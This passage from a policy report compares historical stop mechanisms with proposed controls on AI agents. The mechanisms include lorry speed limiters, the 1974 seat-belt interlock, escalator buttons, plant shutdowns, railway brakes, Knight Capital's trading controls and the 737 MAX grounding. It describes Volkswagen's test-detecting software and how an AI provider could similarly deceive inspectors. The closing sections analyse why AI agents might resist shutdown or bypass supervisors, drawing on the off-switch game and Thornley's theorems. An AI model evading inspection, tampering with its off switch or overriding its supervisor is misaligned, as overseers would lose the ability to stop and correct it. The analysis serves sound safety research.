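Fixed limiters for lorries have a much longer record. The EU has required them on new heavy lorries since 1994, set to at most 90 km/h, and later extended the rule to lorries above 3.5 tonnes. In a 2013 evaluation for the European Commission, the consultancy Transport & Mobility Leuven estimated that limiters had reduced fatal motorway accidents involving heavy vehicles by about 9%. That figure, too, came largely from a model of speeds and risks.

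In a 2012 study for the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, Hanowski and colleagues examined records of more than 15,000 crashes from 20 fleets. Lorries with limiters had crashes of the kinds a limiter could plausibly affect at about half the rate of lorries without them. Fleets that choose limiters may also train their drivers better or avoid risky routes, so the limiters probably don't account for the whole difference.

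Opponents argue that slow lorries among fast cars cause crashes, as cars brake behind them or change lanes to pass. Research for the US Federal Highway Administration compared states that set a lower limit for lorries with states that set one limit for all vehicles, and found no consistent difference in safety. Limiters do make overtaking between lorries very slow. If a lorry doing 90 km/h has to gain 80 metres to safely pass another doing 88 km/h, it blocks a lane for 144 seconds and travels 3.6 kilometres in that time.

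Tampering is another persistent problem. A lorry's limiter depends on a signal from a speed sensor. Some European drivers have put a magnet on this sensor, mainly to falsify the tachograph, the device that records their driving hours. If the signal reads zero, a limiter that relies on it also stops working, even if the limiter itself is intact.

In the United States, two federal agencies proposed requiring speed limiters on new heavy vehicles in 2016 and asked for comments on maximum speeds of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They estimated that the lowest setting would save between 162 and 498 lives a year and the highest between 27 and 96. The American Trucking Associations, which represents many large carriers, had petitioned for a rule in 2006. Many large fleets already limited their trucks voluntarily, so a rule would have imposed the same restriction on their competitors. An association of owner-drivers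 opposed the proposal. The agencies withdrew it in July 2025, citing safety concerns and gaps in the data on costs and benefits.

### Limiters for drivers who have broken the law

Some American legislatures have instead targeted drivers with a record of dangerous driving. The District of Columbia passed the first such law in February 2024. According to Yahoodik and colleagues, it requires active systems in the vehicles of drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving. Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025. Virginia's law allows courts to order these systems for some reckless drivers from July 2026, and Washington's takes effect in 2029.

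In 2024 California's legislature voted to require advisory systems in all new cars from 2030, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The laws for offenders apply to far fewer drivers but restrain them firmly, which advisory systems would not have done. A conviction gives the state a reason to restrict a driver that it doesn't have for the public at large.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

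The United States had already tried a stricter device on ordinary motorists. In 1972 federal regulators required cars built between August 1973 and August 1975 to have either restraints that work without any action by the occupant, such as airbags, or seat belts with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most manufacturers chose the interlock because it was cheaper.

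The interlock used sensors in the front seats to detect occupants. The sensors couldn't reliably distinguish a passenger from a dog or a bag of groceries, so a driver might have to buckle the belt around the groceries before the car would start. Belt use was higher in the new cars than in the previous year's models, which had only a warning buzzer and light. But many owners were furious, and some disconnected the system.

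In October 1974, about a year after the cars had gone on sale, Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. It lifted the restriction on buzzers in 2012 but still does not allow regulators to require the interlock.

The anger also delayed airbags. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found that airbags and other automatic restraints were feasible and affordable, but he suspended the requirement for them because he expected the public to resist. A federal requirement for airbags in every new car took full effect only in the late 1990s.

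The interlock's main faults were that it penalized people who had done nothing wrong and gave them no easy way around a false alarm. It also mainly protected the drivers it inconvenienced, who could reasonably say that the risk was their own business. New York's speed limiter avoids much of this because it leaves the vehicle usable, has a 15-second override and protects other people on the road. It made similar errors at first, such as applying a service road's lower limit to the faster road beside it, but the city corrected its map by hand. An AI throttle that often blocked harmless work would invite the same reaction as the interlock, and might turn customers and legislators against better safeguards too.

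### Volkswagen's diesel software

Users could see the interlock fail, but neither drivers nor inspectors could see Volkswagen's emission controls failing. US law limited diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs. Regulators checked compliance in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect that test. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the laboratory procedure, the emission controls worked fully and the car passed. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

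Road tests exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment, and the university published the results in 2014. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit on the road, while a BMW generally met it. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and carried out a recall, but California's regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its models for the following year.

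The US Environmental Protection Agency said that about 482,000 American cars had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of far larger settlements with customers and authorities. The EU began requiring on-road emission tests that year.

Volkswagen could also easily have cheated a rule that specified hardware, because its cars did contain emission controls. The cheating worked because the test was predictable and the cars' software could detect when it was taking place. An AI provider could apply a strict throttle to accounts it recognised as an inspector's and a looser one to those of paying customers. Inspectors would need records from normal operation and test accounts that the provider couldn't identify. They would also have to make sure that the records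 were complete.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Vehicle limiters depend on speed, which is measured the same way in every vehicle and which decades of crash data relate to harm. An AI throttle could limit any of several quantities, and no such data exist for any of them. A count of actions is also easier to manipulate than speed. A car has to go faster to cover more kilometres in an hour, but an agent can replace a hundred separate deletions with one command that deletes a whole folder. A useful limit would have to count the files affected as well as the commands.

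The second condition is that a legal limit exists before anyone builds the device. The speed-assistance rules list the road signs that the system must recognise in each EU country, so engineers can design for them. An AI throttle usually has no such limit to enforce, which also weakens the philosophical case for requiring a throttle. A single limit for every task would resemble a governor fixed at 65 mph. If the limit varied with the task, the throttle would have to recognise what the agent was doing, which is harder than reading a road sign. Thatcham's results show that even sign reading fails often enough to matter.

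New York's fleet suggests how limits could be set for AI systems without a standard number. The city, as the owner, sets the speed threshold and can change it for each vehicle, but the driver cannot. A company that deploys AI agents could likewise set limits for each database or payment system that neither the agents nor the employees who use them could change. The comparison is closest when the owner has its own reasons to want the limit, such as avoiding the bills and lawsuits that follow an accident. It is weaker for a private customer who owns the agent and wants it to run faster.

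A third condition is that the authorities can identify and inspect the product. Regulators approve each type of car before it goes on sale, and a number plate links each car to its owner. Under EU rules, inspectors must be able to check the speed-assistance system during a car's periodic roadworthiness test. An AI model on a provider's servers could be easier to monitor than a car, because the provider can record every request. But the provider can also change the software overnight, so an approval could soon apply to a version that is no longer in use.

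Open-weight models largely fail the third condition, because users don't register their copies and can remove any throttle from the surrounding software. Limiters on graphics chips might again give inspectors a physical product to check, but they raise other difficulties. Restrictions on people with a record of misuse are hard to enforce for a similar reason. A court can order a limiter for a convicted driver's car because it can identify both the driver and the car, whereas a banned AI customer may open another account under a false name or download a model that needs no account.

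## What happened when factories, railways and markets had to install stops

A stop mechanism depends on a person or sensor to recognise a danger and trigger it. They may fail to trigger it when they should, or trigger it without good reason. Measures that reduce one failure often increase the other, and industries that have had to fit stops have been adjusting that balance for more than a century.

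### Escalators: a button anyone may press

An escalator is the simplest case, because the danger is visible and anyone present may press the stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and that two pulled at him briefly before moving on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

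Some riders did try to help, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. They may not have noticed the button or known they were allowed to press it. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to look for them before stepping on. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person ahead of her pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury. One rescue can't show that the campaign worked, especially as the rescuer was standing right in front of her.

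Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Engineers have made ordinary halts less dangerous with a "glide stop", which in Washington brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), but an emergency stop still takes effect at once. In London, anyone who uses an emergency system without reasonable cause can be fined. The fine deters only people who expect to be identified, and it is difficult to identify who pressed a button that anyone can reach.

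### Process plants: a stop in the right order

Operators shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order because suddenly cutting the power can cause a disaster. If a reactor's contents give off heat, they would first shut off the supply of fresh chemicals, keep the cooling pumps running until the reaction has died down, and only then cut the power.

Industrial plants have layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm, an automatic system shuts the process down if a reading crosses a threshold, and a relief valve releases excess pressure. If the operator misses one alarm in 10, and the shutdown system and the valve each fail once in 100 emergencies, all three fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. That figure assumes the layers fail independently. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical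 plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

False alarms can also cause harm, because restarting a plant is dangerous. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while operators were starting up a unit. Many plants therefore use several sensors and decide by vote whether to shut down. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of real emergencies and reports an emergency in 1% of checks when there is none.

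| Rule for shutting down | Emergencies missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors is enough | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two of three sensors must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

The third rule is one of the few measures that make both failures rarer, but it depends on the monitors being independent. Three monitors built on the same AI model may all overlook the same thing, so voting would help them much less than it would help three separate pressure gauges.

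Automatic systems still leave many decisions to people, who may misread what they see. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms went off for high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a familiar condensation problem. Toxic gas escaped and killed four workers.

Others see the danger but hesitate to stop production. In 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe and kept the unit running while they looked for the source. The pipe ruptured and a vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped. About 15,000 local people sought medical treatment. California then required refineries to authorise every employee to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one, because that operator knows the safe sequence. A similar rule would suit an AI agent halfway through a set of payments, where a clerk may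 notice the error but not know which steps still have to finish.

### Industrial robots: slower when people are near

A robot arm can kill someone before anyone can reach a stop button. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, therefore combines a speed limit with a stop. When a worker programs a robot by hand inside its fence, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The worker also holds a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch, because a startled person may do either.

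Some newer robots work without a fence. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must be able to come to rest before that person reaches it. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

distance = 1.6·(t₁ + t₂) + v·t₁ + v·t₂/2 + safety margin

Here 1.6 metres per second is the assumed walking speed, v is the robot's speed towards the person, t₁ is the system's reaction time and t₂ is the robot's braking time. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4 needs 1.1 metres plus the margin. At 250 millimetres per second the same brakes stop it in 0.1 seconds, and the 1.1 metres falls to 0.36. The robot can run at full speed while nobody is near, which partly answers the objection that a single limit suits no task well. An AI agent could similarly run fast on a test copy of a database and slowly on the live one.

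These safeguards fail when people bypass them. In 1981 Kenji Urada, an engineer at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, reportedly climbed over a safety fence instead of opening the gate, which would have cut the robot's power. The robot crushed him. A later review of US records by Larry Layne found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017, many of them during maintenance, when workers must get close. The records don't show how many deaths the speed limits and interlocks prevented.

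### Railways: from the brake to the message

On nineteenth-century American freight trains, brakemen ran along the roofs to turn a hand brake on each car. An 1893 law required enough cars to have power brakes for the driver to control the train's speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. It didn't specify how many, so a 1903 amendment set the minimum at half the cars in a train and let the federal regulator raise it.

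In the type of air brake that became standard, falling pressure in the pipe along the train applies the brakes, so a burst hose stops the train. At Armagh in 1889, a crew divided a stalled train whose brakes lacked this feature. The rear carriages rolled back down the hill into another train, killing about 80 people. Parliament then allowed the government to require self-applying brakes on passenger trains.

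British signalling rules used the same principle. A guard whose train had stalled walked back and clipped small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Perez points out that a breakdown in communication therefore meant "stop". An AI agent that keeps working when it loses contact with its supervisor has the opposite default.

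Passengers presented a harder problem, because they may see a danger before the driver does but can't judge where the train should stop. A law of 1868 required a way for them to communicate with the crew. A 1933 rule book describes a handle that stopped the train and carried a notice of a £5 penalty for improper use. Modern alarms have largely gone back to alerting the crew. According to BSI's *Railway applications, passenger alarm system, system requirements for mainline rail*, the driver may keep the train moving or choose a safe place to stop. This choice matters because a tunnel is often the worst place to stop. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform, or if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm, which covers cases where the driver can't respond.

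A message helps only if someone understands and answers it. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by RAIB, Britain's official rail accident investigator, describes how smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train on 25 August 2013. A passenger pulled the alarm as the train was leaving, and it stopped after about five metres, with its front in the tunnel. The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were saying "fight".

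Over almost three minutes, passengers in other carriages set off six more alarms. The driver mistook them for the first one sounding again, since his training had covered only one alarm at a time. He left the cab without his radio to investigate. Two controllers watched on camera as people climbed out between the carriages, but couldn't reach the driver. About 13 passengers, including children, had got out this way before he opened the doors, just under four minutes after the train stopped.

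No injuries were reported, and the passengers had faced almost no danger from fire. Climbing out was riskier, because they could have fallen onto the track. The brake had worked, but nobody told the passengers that help was coming, and the rules kept the doors shut until the driver had checked which ones opened into the tunnel. Earlier, staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and the controllers had 73 seconds to tell the driver to stay at the platform, but they did not.

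Railway Gazette quotes the chief inspector as saying that staff training covered Holland Park for some years and then dropped it. In 2023 smoke entered another train as it left Clapham Common, and an alarm stopped the train partly in the tunnel. RAIB found that about 100 of some 500 passengers climbed out.

Railways also get false alarms. The operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which Gazette (2019) says caused about 4,100 minutes of delay, or 19 minutes each. Offenders face fines of up to £1,000. But RailStaff reports that 13% of the company's 89 alarms over five months in 2021 came from people who wanted help, and an ordinary help button might have served them better than the threat of a fine.

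Somebody has to keep a machine safe even after it stops. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, using too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. A locomotive caught fire that night, and the firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. Without an engine running to maintain the air pressure, the air brakes gradually weakened. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. In response, regulators tightened the rules on securing parked trains.

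### Knight Capital and the stops for automated trading

Financial markets are the closest precedent for fast AI agents because the machines there are programs that act thousands of times a minute. In the days before 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that, on the missed server, switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had stopped that function from detecting when an order was complete.

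When the market opened, the old server responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of its own. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but nobody treated them as alerts. During the crisis, staff quickly undid the latest change, a natural first response to faulty software. Removing the new software from the seven servers that had it activated the old function there too and made the losses worse.

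The case makes it possible to compare the controls that markets now use:

| Control | Would it have limited Knight's loss? |
|---|---|
| Cap on the size of one order | Hardly, because the trades averaged about 100 shares |
| Cap on the total position | Yes, very quickly |
| Throttle on repeated orders | Yes, if it counted orders across all servers |
| Kill function that cancels orders and blocks new ones | Yes, but only after someone decided to use it |
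| Speed bump | No, because it delays orders without limiting their number |
| Market-wide halt | No, because it responds to a fall in the whole market |

Knight had a $2 million position limit for the account that accumulated the shares, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes. At that average pace, a working limit would have taken effect within about a second, faster than a person could have responded.

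An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic checks that reject orders above preset limits. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for breaking it. Many American exchanges now also offer a kill switch. The US futures regulator proposed in 2015 to make such switches compulsory but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

EU rules, in force since 2018, are more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at every exchange immediately. It must cap the value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also have a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm chooses that number. This throttle is almost exactly the action budget that engineers have proposed for AI agents.

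Speed bumps, by contrast, protect some traders from others. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable, so that it can update certain prices before faster traders exploit outdated ones. This delay would not contain a runaway program. The main lesson for AI is that a delay and a cap are different kinds of speed limit.

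### Whether a trading halt calms a market

After American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts. Trading now pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The pauses are meant to give people time to check the news and find buyers.

Critics fear that trading halts create a magnet effect. A trader who wants to sell and sees that the market is close to a halt may sell at once for fear of being locked in. If many traders do the same, they push prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, models this effect and finds that a halt can increase volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold.

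China had the clearest apparent case of trading halts making a fall worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within half an hour of opening, and reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days and blamed a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a halt. However, the market was already weak that week, so the halts may have accelerated a fall that would have happened anyway.

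The American trading halts of March 2020 went better. The market paused on four days, but the index never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and market participants found no significant evidence of a magnet effect, though its members had designed or used the system they were judging. The gap between thresholds probably matters. In China, the threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a pause. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers only another pause.

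Studies of individual shares disagree as well. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggers a short auction instead of preventing further price moves. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared trading after halts on the New York Stock Exchange with trading after similar price movements that led to no halt. Volatility was 50% to 115% higher on the first full day after a halt, though the news that prompted the halts may explain some of that difference.

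A very short pause can be enough to halt a fall in prices when the sellers are machines. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, which made it hard to price funds that held many of the halted shares. Pausing thousands of AI agents one at a time could cause similar confusion if each waited for results from the others.

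The evidence favours short pauses with wide gaps between thresholds, but it doesn't show that halts always calm a market. Traders rush to act before a halt (the magnet effect) only if they know where the threshold is and gain by acting early. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't react this way, but a firm that expects a regulator to halt its agents might hurry to finish the agents' work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the conditions for starting again

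Regulators can also halt a whole class of machines. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, faulty readings from one sensor led flight-control software to repeatedly push the nose down. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

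Those instructions included a stop, two switches that pilots could flip to cut power to the motor the software was using. On the second flight the crew flipped them and they worked as designed, but at high speed the crew couldn't turn the heavy manual wheel that was supposed to replace the motor, so they couldn't control the aircraft. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again.

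China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA acted on 13 March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. Its order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next landing.

The order set no date for the aircraft's return. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after 20 months, and even then no aircraft could carry passengers until its operator had completed a list of corrections, including new software. Pilots also needed new training. Perez describes the process as a sequence from detection and halt to repair, validation and conditional return, and finds no counterpart in AI governance. Under such a process, a firm knows what it has to prove, and a regulator has a reason to resist commercial pressure for an early restart.

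A rule that halts work for a fixed period is easier to write but harder to defend. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with a similar one, but the dispute had added to the uncertainty, and rigs left the Gulf of Mexico.

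The assumption was more reasonable for the 737 MAX, since every aircraft ran the same flawed software. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws, which supports halting all of them when one fails dangerously. The case for a general halt is much weaker if the fault lies in the access one deployer gave its agent.

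## Whether an AI system lets itself be stopped: theory and laboratory tests

Unlike an escalator, an AI agent might try to keep its stop button from working, because it picks actions that advance its task and a halted agent can't finish the task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." On this argument, an agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it didn't fear death and nobody had told it to protect itself.

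Others have replied that a machine would resist being stopped only if someone programmed it to value its own survival. To settle the question, researchers turned the argument into mathematical models and later tested real AI systems. The models describe machines as having goals and preferences. These terms are shorthand for patterns in what a machine chooses and don't imply that it has feelings.

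### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models one decision by a robot that is supposed to serve a human's interests but doesn't know exactly what they are. The robot can take an action whose value to the human is U, which she knows and the robot doesn't. It has three choices: act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

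Suppose the robot's information gives an 80% chance that U is +10 and a 20% chance that it is −20.

| Robot's choice | If U is +10 | If U is −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring is worth twice as much as acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. The robot gains because the human's decision gives it information about U. A lightning strike would also stop the robot but would give it no information about U, so the robot would have good reason to protect itself from lightning.

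People do make mistakes, however. If the human gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8·(1 − e)·10 − 0.2·e·20 = 8 − 12e

At an error rate of 10%, that comes to 6.8, still well above 4. At one third it equals 4, and at higher error rates the robot does better by acting without asking.

The human's two kinds of mistake don't affect the robot's reason to defer equally. If her only mistake is failing to block some harmful actions, deferring can't be worse than acting at once, since the robot would have taken those actions anyway. If her only mistake is blocking good actions, the robot no longer gains by deferring once she blocks half of them. Needless stops can injure riders on an escalator, and in this model they also weaken the robot's reason to accept any stop.

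The fixed error rate in the example is harsher than the assumption in the original paper, where the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U also follows a bell curve, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

advantage = σ²·r − |μ|·c

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, μ is its best estimate of U, r is the average rate at which the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best estimate. The first term is the value her judgement adds. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she pressed the button at random. The robot therefore has a strong reason to defer when it is uncertain and she is perceptive, but little reason when it is confident and she is erratic.

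If the robot is certain that U is +10, it gains nothing by deferring. Acting yields 10, and so does deferring to a human who never errs. If she errs 1% of the time, deferring yields 9.9, so the robot does better by bypassing her. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain that U is +10 will also bypass its supervisor when U is actually −20.

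Designers can't solve this by making a robot doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. A developer competing on performance would therefore have some reason to prefer a more confident agent, even though that agent would be harder to correct.

### Where the game's guarantee weakens

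The game has one round, and the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. An agent with access to a company's records and the internet has many such sources.

Later work changed how the model treats the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the robot's uncertainty as a random draw whose rules both players know. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version unrealistically assumes that an irrational human picks the worse option. They model a person who usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes. With such a person, a machine never defers if it treats its estimate of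 her wishes as exact, but may defer, depending on the case, if it tracks its uncertainty. Representing uncertainty is therefore necessary for a working off switch but doesn't guarantee one.

Benavoli and colleagues also find a problem in how developers collect training data. Developers commonly show people two answers from a model and ask which is better, with no option to say that the two can't be compared. Someone torn between a tactful answer and a frank one may pick differently on different days. The system being trained treats this inconsistency as error, and it has less reason to defer to a human who seems error-prone. They propose letting people decline to rank such pairs and show that this restores the original result, although the system then has to learn several competing standards instead of one.

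A further complication is that an AI agent may know things its supervisor doesn't. For example, an agent repairing a server may see an error log showing that the repair is safe. A supervisor who can't see the log might reasonably veto the repair, which gives the agent a reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer less as well as more, even when both sides play as well as possible. Requiring detailed reports to supervisors may be sensible for other reasons, but it wouldn't necessarily make agents easier to stop.

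### Learning from interruptions

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about its supervisor. A robot that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without such reasoning, because it receives less reward when people stop it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed which task it does. In a different setting, the same process could teach a robot to disable its stop button.

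Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act in the way that would work best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary override of the learner's behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings, such as rain.

The effect of a shutdown then depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, judges a step by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, whatever the robot actually does next. A forced shutdown therefore doesn't lower the robot's estimate of the value of going outside. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that really followed, so repeated shutdowns lower the estimate. "Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible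 with a small change, which is to use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

The proofs for these two algorithms assume that the world has a finite number of situations, that the robot can get from any situation to any other, and that it tries everything repeatedly, so they don't cover irreversible accidents. The robot also has to explore, and constant interruptions could prevent that, so the proofs allow it to ignore some presses of the button early on. Under one permitted schedule, it could still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps, which would probably be too many for an emergency stop in a factory. Designers can lower that figure, but the robot then learns more slowly.

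Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised learner in a much larger class of environments. They leave open whether it holds for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Reinforcement learning for today's language models mostly uses policy-search methods, so these proofs don't cover it.

Scheduled stops raise a separate difficulty. If people switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that behaves as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so. This behavior keeps it from resisting a stop but may make it harder to reach a safe state. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

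### Three theorems about the shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem arises only for agents that can affect their own shutdown. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, can't interfere with the people who run it, so its preferences don't matter.

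The First Theorem concerns an agent that can change the odds that its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0, the expected values of these choices are 5, 9 and 1, so it tries to prevent the press. If it values shutting down more than staying on, it tries to cause one. Any preference between the two outcomes is enough to make the agent try to influence the button.

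The theorem applies to an agent that meets six conditions. The agent looks at least one step ahead. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. It prefers a better chance of a better outcome. It doesn't mind a shift in probability between outcomes it values equally. Finally, it cares about tampering with the button only because of the results.

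The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows why it is hard to make such an agent useful. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts before being shut down, either early or late, which makes 36 possible pairs of one short run and one long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run. It must then prefer four facts in the long run to three in the short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, which accounts for at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which may give it a reason to interfere with the button.

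This result needs a further condition, called completeness, under which the agent always either prefers one of two outcomes or values them exactly equally.

Interfering with a shutdown button takes time and computing power. The Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere. In Thornley's example, an agent prefers discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, so it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Tasks with many steps require patience, so developers who train agents to handle longer projects may also be making them willing to give up more to keep running.

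The theorems also tell designers where to look for a solution, because a safe agent must break at least one condition. Thornley considers several:

- Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering. But it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or its dislike might give way when enough was at stake.
- They could make the agent impatient, which would also make it less useful.
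- They could give it incomplete preferences, so that it neither prefers one length of run to the other nor values them equally.

The last idea also describes some human choices. A person may be unable to choose between two careers, and still be unable to choose after one of them offers slightly more pay. If she had valued them exactly equally, the extra pay would have decided it. An agent could prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length but have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley was still exploring this idea in 2024, and had found no condition that developers could clearly get a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly keep the agent easy to shut down.

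The off-switch game doesn't contradict these results, because the First Theorem assumes that tampering changes only the chance of a shutdown and not what happens if the agent stays on. In the game, tampering changes both. A robot that defers to a reliable human stays on only when its action is worth +10, while one that disables the switch also stays on when the action is worth −20. The theorem applies most directly to an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects to learn nothing when someone presses the button.

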